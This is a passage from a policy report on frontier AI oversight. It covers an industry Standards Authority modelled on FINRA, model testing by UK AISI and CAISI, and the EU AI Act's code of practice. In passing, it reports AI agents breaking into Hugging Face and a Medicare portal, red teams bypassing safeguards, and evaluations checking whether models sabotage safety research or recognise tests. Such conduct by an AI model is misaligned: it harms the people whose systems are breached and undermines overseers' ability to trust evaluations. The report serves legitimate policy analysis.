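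The leadership is also unsettled. According to 李, the group has discussed Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, for senior posts. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Some of the people on the list had not yet been formally approached. An adviser on the foundation's board would have a conflict of interest when the Authority judged OpenAI, and the plans reported so far do not cover how the Authority would handle it.

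The plan also shows no sign of a role for other countries. The three chief executives wanted the United States to lead. On 22 September, two days before the plan became public, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). A common format for incident reports would be of little use to a host government unless the rules also required companies to send the reports to that government.

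### How far the comparison with FINRA holds

FINRA is a private, industry-funded body, but it gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes how the industry, through FINRA and its predecessors, wrote rules, inspected firms, investigated violations, and disciplined or expelled members. The SEC supervises FINRA, reviews its rules, and keeps authority over its most important decisions.

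US law also requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to leave the business, so firms have a reason to accept its lesser penalties.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority, as planned | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Voluntary | Undecided, with no legal duty to join | Compulsory for most brokerage firms |
| Rules | Guidance | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Binding rules |
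| Inspection | None in its published criteria | Undecided; it may test models | Yes |
| Penalties | None in its published criteria | Not announced | Discipline, up to expulsion |
| Public agency above it | None | None | SEC |

The companies have therefore copied FINRA's private funding and industry expertise without the legal powers that make it a regulator. Currently, a developer that disliked the Authority's verdict on a model could leave. Stan notes that the Authority's enforcement powers have not been set out. Without a law, strong powers would probably have to rest on contracts in which the members agree to penalties.

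SEC supervision also gives FINRA some protection against antitrust suits. Three competitors who agreed privately on when a model is safe to release, or on which rivals' models need testing, would probably be more exposed to such suits. That risk could lead the Authority to set modest standards on matters such as test methods and to avoid decisions to hold a model back.

### The case for self-regulation and the case against

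Supporters of a FINRA for AI mostly argue that the government is too slow. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) points out that frontier AI changes faster than ordinary federal rulemaking can. The Cato Institute suggests that independent technical organisations could keep updating the standards for evaluating models, and that only some models would need to meet them. Industry money could also pay for specialists and computing power that a public agency may struggle to afford.

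These are good reasons to have a private body do the technical work, but weaker reasons to have no public agency supervising it. Most people who gave them in the summer of 2026 had a supervised body in mind. An agency can review standards that others have written without keeping pace with every new model.

Even so, a private body might help with the problem Anthropic described when it dropped its pledge to pause: a careful developer loses ground if it acts alone. If the leading developers all accepted the same tests, none would lose much by taking them. This would work only if the companies most likely to race ahead joined.

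Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves. Bill Gates said in September 2026 that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks that reducing the risks will take strong legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. If that is right, OpenAI already had the relevant information, but nobody had the power to make it act.

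Others object to the FINRA model itself. A 2025 article in the Washington Examiner argued that FINRA and similar bodies should be abolished because they are opaque and unaccountable and exercise powers that belong to government. That criticism applies more strongly to the planned Authority, because the SEC oversees FINRA but would not oversee the Authority. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a more basic doubt, according to 李, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation to answer public concern, whether or not it solves the problem.

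Another worry is that the Authority could shut out the founders' rivals, particularly developers of open-weight models. Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to be part of the first round of evaluations. But the Authority would define which models need evaluation, and any developer whose models became capable enough could later face standards that its competitors had written.

Those standards could become hard to avoid even if they stayed voluntary. Illinois already requires developers to use third-party evaluators, and a state or a large customer could accept only evaluators that the Authority had certified. A requirement that developers be able to monitor or withdraw a model after release might be sensible for safety, but no open-weight developer could meet it. Whatever their motives, the founders would then have raised their competitors' costs.

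Open membership, published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this risk. A brokerage firm that thinks FINRA has treated it unfairly can appeal to the SEC. Under the current plan, a developer with the same complaint about the Authority could not appeal to any public agency and would probably have to sue.

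## Testing of models by government institutes and independent evaluators

Two government institutes, UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, already test models. Neither has a legal right to access them, so both depend on agreements with the developers. The companies planning the Standards Authority have not decided whether it should test models too.

### How an access agreement works

An access agreement is usually a memorandum of understanding between one developer and one government. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American ones in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had updated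 their agreements by then. The British government signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. Microsoft has agreed to tests in both countries, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

The British memoranda cover much more than testing. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) also covers AI services for government departments, a version of Google's Gemini model based on England's national curriculum, and scientific tools for British researchers. It addresses access for testers in only half a sentence, which says Google DeepMind will give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum does not define "priority", name any models or set a deadline for providing access.

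The government is in an awkward position because it hopes to make more use of Gemini while its own institute looks for faults in it. Under the memorandum, taking part neither helps nor hurts Google when it bids for public contracts. That protects Google's competitors, but it doesn't remove the temptation to go easy on a partner.

The 2024 American agreements provide for access to "major new models" both before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The version testers receive matters as much as the timing. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester who sees only refusals cannot tell whether the model has the knowledge to answer.

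*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK AI Security Institute wrote before changing its name in February 2025, asks for access to two versions of a model, the one the company plans to release and a "helpful only" version that has not been trained to refuse requests. The institute also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks). It asks to talk regularly with the company's testers and to compare their results with its own.

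Some developers give government institutes more access to their models than the public gets. In 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, test models with no guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its internal monitoring models, CyberScoop reported. CAISI also often receives models with reduced or removed safeguards. But each company decides how much access to give. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), evaluators tested models from two developers. They could read the full chain of thought, meaning the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, for Anthropic's models but not for GPT-5.

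UK AISI's early account lists four areas of testing: misuse, especially for chemical, biological and cyber attacks; effects on society, such as manipulation of people's beliefs; the ability to act autonomously; and the strength of safeguards. The institute planned to start with quick tests and move on to slower ones if the results were worrying.

| Level of testing | What testers do | How long it takes |
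|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated questions and tasks across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report |
| Standard | Work by hand to draw out abilities, devise new attacks and bring in some outside experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Carry out full red-teaming by experts, sometimes with studies of human users | Several weeks |

Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. They give the most direct evidence of whether a model would help someone cause harm, but they are among the slowest tests. A company that hands over a model shortly before launch can therefore rule out these studies without refusing them. UK AISI tries to save time by designing its experiments and drafting its reports before the model arrives.

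The developer and the testing government see the results. In the United States, evaluators from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. UK AISI gives its staff access to information only when they need it, and uses code names for companies and each testing exercise. It also avoids revealing its full methods to developers. It has suggested that companies guarantee not to log its tests, since a company with a record of the questions could train its next model to pass them.

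Neither the Google DeepMind memorandum nor NIST's announcements include a commitment to publish a report or require the developer to act on the testers' findings. NIST expects the American agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements".

Companies often make improvements after testing. According to NIST (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic both described specific security fixes that followed joint work by CAISI and UK AISI. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, told The New York Times that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us" (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). Companies have good commercial reasons to fix jailbreaks that government testers find, since criminals might find them later. Their incentive to act is weaker when the only remedy is to delay a launch.

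Developers can easily leave these agreements. One that stopped supplying models to UK AISI would face some embarrassment but no legal penalty. The Google DeepMind memorandum runs for 36 months, but it is voluntary and not legally binding, so it needs no exit clause. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* and its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* contain the same disclaimer. NIST's announcements of the American agreements mention no exit terms.

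### A joint American and British test

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes published their first joint results in November 2024, in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They had tested the model before its release on 22 October, examining its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards worked.

Calling the US and UK AI Safety Institutes' tests "joint" is slightly generous, since the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). This let them cover more ground than either could alone, but neither repeated the other's experiments to see whether the results held. To assess the safeguards, the American team used a language model to grade Claude's answers automatically. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) includes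 the grader's instructions, so outsiders can see how it worked.

*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, published by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, described the results on biology and safeguards as alarming. It cited the model's strong performance on biological research when it could use specialist software, and significant shortcomings in its safeguards. The two findings are more worrying together than separately, because safeguards matter most when a model has dangerous capabilities.

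Anthropic received the findings before it released the model. The public had to wait until 19 November, four weeks after the release, and then got only the American results on biology. The good reasons for withholding details of biological tests don't explain why a short summary was not published at launch.

The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model the same way in December 2024. The tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but not safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

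### What the institutes test now

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased advanced models. It concentrates on national security and also uses its tests to compare American AI with that of other countries. The Commerce Department has also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. Because CAISI both helps companies deal with Washington and tests their products, it needs to be careful about its independence.

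UK AISI's red team tries to get models to give answers that their developers want to prevent. The New York Times watched it get a list of materials and step-by-step instructions for a lethal mixture from a leading system, which the newspaper agreed not to name. The team also bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. Six hours is not long for a determined attacker, although few attackers are as skilled as this team.

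Besides these tests of what a model can do when someone pushes it, UK AISI has begun to test what a model will do on its own. Souly and colleagues placed models in simulated scenarios as research assistants inside an AI company and looked for signs that they would sabotage safety research. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released.

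Tests for misalignment are newer and harder to interpret than tests of ability. The UK AI Security Institute explains in *Investigating models for misalignment* that it has to determine whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity. A model might behave well only because it has recognised the test, so Souly and colleagues also examined whether the models could distinguish a test from real use. If a model can, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

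### Evaluators outside government

Developers also bring in private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. These organisations get access through contracts with the developers. They can specialise in ways that a government institute may not, and developers can use them in countries that have no such institute.

UK AISI argues that outside evaluators are valuable largely because they have no conflict of interest and can choose which risks to examine. A contract can undermine both advantages by letting the developer decide which version the evaluator sees, how long it has and what it may publish. Under those terms, even an honest evaluator can produce an incomplete report. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, and none of the companies had promised to let evaluators report without interference.

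Government institutes don't rely on developers for their income, and they can use secret intelligence about what terrorists or hostile states are trying to do. But they share private evaluators' basic weakness of depending on developers for access. The Illinois law requires outside review, but the developer may still be able to choose a reviewer it finds convenient.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using research centres that the US government funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the government's assessments. The centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Adding another reviewer would take time, but these centres already have secure facilities and technical staff.

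### American testing policy in 2026

The Federation made that proposal in response to Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026. The order moved much of the responsibility for testing towards the national security agencies. They must develop classified tests of how well models can hack, with a classified threshold. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not publicly define.

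Participating developers are then asked to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners". These organisations, which include operators of critical infrastructure, get early access so that they can protect themselves. Thirty days is enough for UK AISI's light and standard tests, but continuing to the elevated tests could take longer.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, both helps set the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. The Federation objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none. Classifying the test questions is sensible, because a developer could otherwise train a model to get the result it wanted. The reason for keeping the criteria for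 trusted partners secret is less clear.

In July the White House began deciding who could use the most advanced models, according to a CNBC report summarised in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had been choosing the partners who could use Mythos, and OpenAI ran a similar programme. CNBC's sources said that both partner lists now needed government approval, but the White House said that participation was voluntary. If the sources are right, a company could in theory refuse, but it would be refusing a government that had blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's models a month earlier.

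The US administration finalized its voluntary hacking tests for AI models on 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Some of those break-ins happened during the developers' own cybersecurity tests, which shows that testing a model's ability to hack can itself be dangerous. The White House planned to discuss the tests with the companies but would not immediately explain how it would measure or report the results, Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. It had also not disclosed when companies would start using the tests, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

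CAISI was getting weaker. In May the Commerce Department took down its announcement of the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI less than a week after posting it, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

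The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press investigation carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In November, the head of CAISI's parent institute was filling in as director. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

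Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

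Some people think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money, which it needs. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down its findings to please the industry. The critics' concern seems more serious while the reports remain secret. If CAISI published its results, outsiders would have some chance of noticing political interference, but at present they would have to rely on leaks.

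### The dispute over British access

In September 2026 the White House also intervened in Britain's testing. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, and announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

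On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the day after Politico's report.

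According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), administration officials wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. This security argument makes some sense for a model that is very good at finding software flaws, because every additional copy or user increases the risk of a leak before defenders have fixed the flaws. But British hospitals and banks also need time to repair their systems, and UK AISI's tests help the British government prepare.

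A senior official also gave Politico a broader reason: "Because they're American companies". That reason would justify the same rule for a model without unusual hacking ability. It also implies that Washington should decide whether an ally's testers get access, even though the agreements are between the British government and the companies.

The request that companies put American testing before British testing came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. At the time, Cairncross, who runs the office, was also due to supervise some of CAISI's senior staff.

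On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) also carried the news, though neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had commented. The public part of the dispute had lasted less than three weeks. Neither British law nor the published memoranda changed during that time, but the White House changed its view and could do so again.

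Anthropic's restriction on Mythos 5.1 would also have excluded the EU's AI Office. The AI Office has a stronger legal position than UK AISI because EU law allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation. But that power probably gives European testers little help when a developer keeps a model off the European market. They would then depend on the company's goodwill and the US government's permission, as UK AISI does.

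### What the institutes share with one another

The American and British institutes agreed in 2024 to develop tests together, share information and exchange staff, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Their cooperation continued under Trump. The UK AI Security Institute praised its work with CAISI to find flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

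The two also belong to an international network of institutes, which has worked to make different countries' tests comparable. In a pilot exercise that NIST describes, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and compared their results. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's team first measured a score of 89.9%. After the teams looked for errors in their procedures, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

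School mathematics is about the easiest thing to test, since each problem has one correct answer. If three expert teams can disagree by several points on it, they could easily disagree by more about whether a model would help someone make a weapon. The teams also found that scores depended on how much effort each put into improving the model's performance before the test. They discussed registering their methods in advance to make later results easier to compare.

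A newer agreement links Britain with Australia. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), published on 25 May, describes plans to share good testing practice and information about new abilities and risks. Australia was still setting up its institute when the overview was published, less than four weeks before OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal.

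Sharing methods saves smaller countries a lot of work, but their institutes also need access to models. Llama was convenient for the pilot because anyone could download it. An institute in Singapore or Australia would need the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and developers have few commercial reasons to sign a separate agreement with every country.

### What a test can establish

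UK AISI judged in *Early lessons* that the science was too immature for independent tests to certify that a model is safe. A test can show that a model is dangerous, as when a red team obtains instructions for a weapon. If the team fails, the model may be safe, or the testers may have run out of time or not found the right approach.

Users can also make a model more capable after its release by giving it better tools, connecting it to other software or training it further. UK AISI admitted that its methods fell far short of drawing out everything a skilled and motivated user might achieve. It also found that a model's hacking ability varied greatly between kinds of task, so a low score on one kind is weak evidence of how the model would do on the others. The institute tests some dangerous abilities through safer substitute tasks, so it needs separate evidence that success on the substitute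 predicts success on the dangerous task.

An institute would sometimes have to recommend delaying a model's release on uncertain evidence, but neither CAISI nor UK AISI could enforce the delay. They can warn the developer and inform their own governments, but their access agreements give them no power to demand repairs or block a release. If an institute published a warning, the company might also be less willing to supply its next model for testing. This gives testers a reason to be tactful even if no company ever threatens to withhold a model.

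The US government has more power than its testing centre. It can impose export controls, and it reportedly approves the lists of early users. Those measures determine who gets a model but don't require the model to pass a safety test first.

The agreements are also built around releases. The 2024 American ones cover access before and after a model's public release, and the 30-day period in the executive order ends at the first release to trusted partners. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, so developers can volunteer them. But a model that a company uses only internally has no release date to trigger testing. The agent that broke into the Australian portal was such a model, and unless OpenAI had offered it for testing, nothing would have prompted either institute to examine it.

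## What the EU AI Act and its code of practice require

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, even if the company has no office in Europe. Testing by UK AISI, by contrast, is voluntary. Developers can choose to meet the Act's duties by following the EU's code of practice, which lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

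### How a foreign developer comes under the Act

Article 2 of the AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, has this wording after the amendments of July 2026. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether it charges for the model or gives it away.

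The European Commission's *General FAQ* also extends the rules to models that a company uses internally, if it uses them in processes essential to a product or service for others, or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. This probably would not cover the OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal, because the agent was doing research inside the company. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

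Article 54, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a model there. The representative checks that the developer has met its duties, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office, which can deal with the representative instead of the developer. A representative that has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why.

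This eases a host government's usual problem, because someone on its own territory must hold the files and answer questions. But the developer chooses this representative, who may be slow to report a client.

### Which models pose systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

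*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text from July 2026, classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

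Computation is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is only a rough guide to danger, since better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computation. Article 51 therefore directs the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress requires it.

*Article 52*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the procedure for classifying models as posing systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will, so it may notify the Commission while the model is still in training. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. If the Commission has designated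 a model itself, the developer must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

### What the developer then has to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, whatever the model's risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, it must:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the AI Office and national authorities to request
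- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, but they lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk.

The developer of a model with systemic risk has four more duties, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. It must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

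The Act's duty to assess and reduce risks covers only those "at Union level", so an American developer could meet it in full and still overlook a danger that arises only in Australia. The Act does not require companies to extend the safeguards they build for Europe, but many of those safeguards will protect people elsewhere anyway, because companies have little reason to maintain a less safe version of the same model.

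These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission gives companies until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change Articles 51 to 55, so frontier developers got no extra time to comply with them. It also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI products that a company builds on its own model. The office will therefore usually supervise both a company's chatbot and the model it runs on, if the company made both.

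### The legal status of the code

Independent experts drafted the code of practice, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have all the same duties under the Act. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. A developer that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses.

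The code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signing it does not make a company immune from enforcement. The recitals of the 2026 amendment likewise state that codes of practice have limited legal effect and grant no "presumption of conformity". A harmonised European standard would grant one once published, and regulators would then have to start by assuming that a developer following the standard meets the duties it covers. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment.

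The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The transparency chapter gives signatories 14 days to answer most requests for information from companies building on their models, according to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the code's vice-chairs. The Safety and Security chapter is much longer and applies only to models with systemic risk.

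### From the framework to the decision to proceed

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the chapter's ten commitments. The first is to write a safety framework, as the Seoul signatories had already promised to do, but the code is more specific about what the framework must contain. A developer has to define levels of risk, describe the safeguards each level calls for, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far. It must also say whether and how governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead with a model.

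A developer must approve its framework at least two weeks before it releases a model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The AI Office should therefore have the framework about a week before launch. The developer must review the framework, including any failures to follow it, at least once a year, and record how and why it made each change. xAI and Google DeepMind both weakened their frameworks in 2025. Both have signed this chapter, Google DeepMind through its parent company, so they must explain such changes to the AI Office.

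While a model is in development, the developer runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. It carries out a full assessment at least once before release.

The assessment begins with a list of risks, four of which are compulsory, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights and society, but it decides which of them its model poses. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the non-profit FAR.AI, a supporter of the code praises its lists of dangerous capabilities and tendencies as the best of their kind.

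For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how harm might occur, tests the model, and gathers other evidence, such as past incidents and interviews with experts. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities multiplied by a range of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate" or "critical". Stelling and colleagues marked companies down for this kind of vagueness in single-word estimates.

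The developer makes the most important decision, which is whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a template for developers, gives the example of a model that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, which poses an unacceptable risk unless there are adequate safeguards. The code does not prescribe this or any other wording.

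The developer must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities, users may later find ways to improve the model, and safeguards may fail. The developer chooses the size of the margin too, but must justify the choice.

A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or withhold the model. Like the Seoul pledge, this rule makes no exception for a company with careless competitors. Anthropic has signed the code but remains free to decide what counts as acceptable, so the rule may constrain it less than its abandoned promise to pause did.

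### Safeguards and outside evaluators

Safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them, including jailbreaks and further training. Developers can choose methods such as filtering the training data, screening prompts and responses, or giving access first to vetted users.

For security, the developer similarly names the attackers it means to keep out, who must include insiders and outside non-state groups, and then takes measures to stop them. It does not have to secure a model less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

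Independent external evaluators must also assess the model. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes exceptions for developers that have already shown the model is as safe as a comparable one and for those that could not find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first avoids repeating expensive tests on a minor update. The second is more worrying because there are few qualified evaluators, and a developer that starts looking late is less likely to find one. The developer has to justify this exception to the AI Office, which can ask when the search began.

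The code sets better terms for evaluators than most developers offered before. It calls for access to the model's internal workings, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. UK AISI has asked for much of this access but needs each company's agreement to get it.

After release, the developer must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a comparable one. The developer may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. This improves on the companies' own 2025 frameworks, which promised evaluators no such freedom. The developer still selects the evaluators, but it must publish its criteria for choosing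 those who test the model after release.

### What the AI Office sees, and when

The developer brings all this together in a model report for the AI Office, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be acceptable. The report includes the test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The developer also describes how it plans to improve the model over the next six months.

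The random examples are a good idea because an official can read them and see whether the developer scored its tests fairly. The AI Office can ask for more examples, but it cannot tell from them whether the developer chose the right tests, which is one reason outside evaluators matter.

The report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as the developer promptly sends its main reasons for going ahead with the release. Europeans may therefore have been using a model for three weeks before officials receive the full report. For its most capable models, the developer normally updates the report every six months, and sooner if something undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

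The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The US government classifies its tests of how well models can hack, so American law might keep the developer of an American model from telling the AI Office how it did on them.

The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information.

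| Decision | What the developer does | What the AI Office or the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model pose systemic risk? | Notifies the Commission; may argue for an exception | Reject the argument; designate a model |
| Which risks matter? | Assesses the four compulsory ones and adds its own | Send information that the developer must take into account |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Sets and justifies its own tiers and safety margin | Question them after seeing the unredacted framework |
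| Who tests the model from outside? | Chooses the evaluators or claims an exception | Examine the reasons |
| Is the model ready for release? | Decides | Demand access, safeguards or withdrawal; no advance approval needed |

The AI Office prefers to raise objections in what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It has held these talks with developers since 2025 and planned to continue them after its formal powers took effect. If the talks fail, it can require a developer to reduce a risk and can impose fines. So a developer initially sets its own thresholds, but the AI Office does not have to accept them.

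### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code of practice. By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole code. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were in both groups.

| Position in September 2026 | Companies | How they show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI; also AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER | Through the code |
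| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI | Through the code for safety; by other means for transparency and copyright |
| Refused | Meta | By other means for everything |

Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, so the Safety and Security chapter does not affect them. The Commission considers that most of the developers the chapter does affect have signed. No Chinese developer is among the signatories.

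The code may require Mistral AI to do more than it did under the Seoul pledges. Mistral had not published a safety framework by December 2025, but as a signatory to the code, it must write one and give it to the AI Office if it offers a model with systemic risk.

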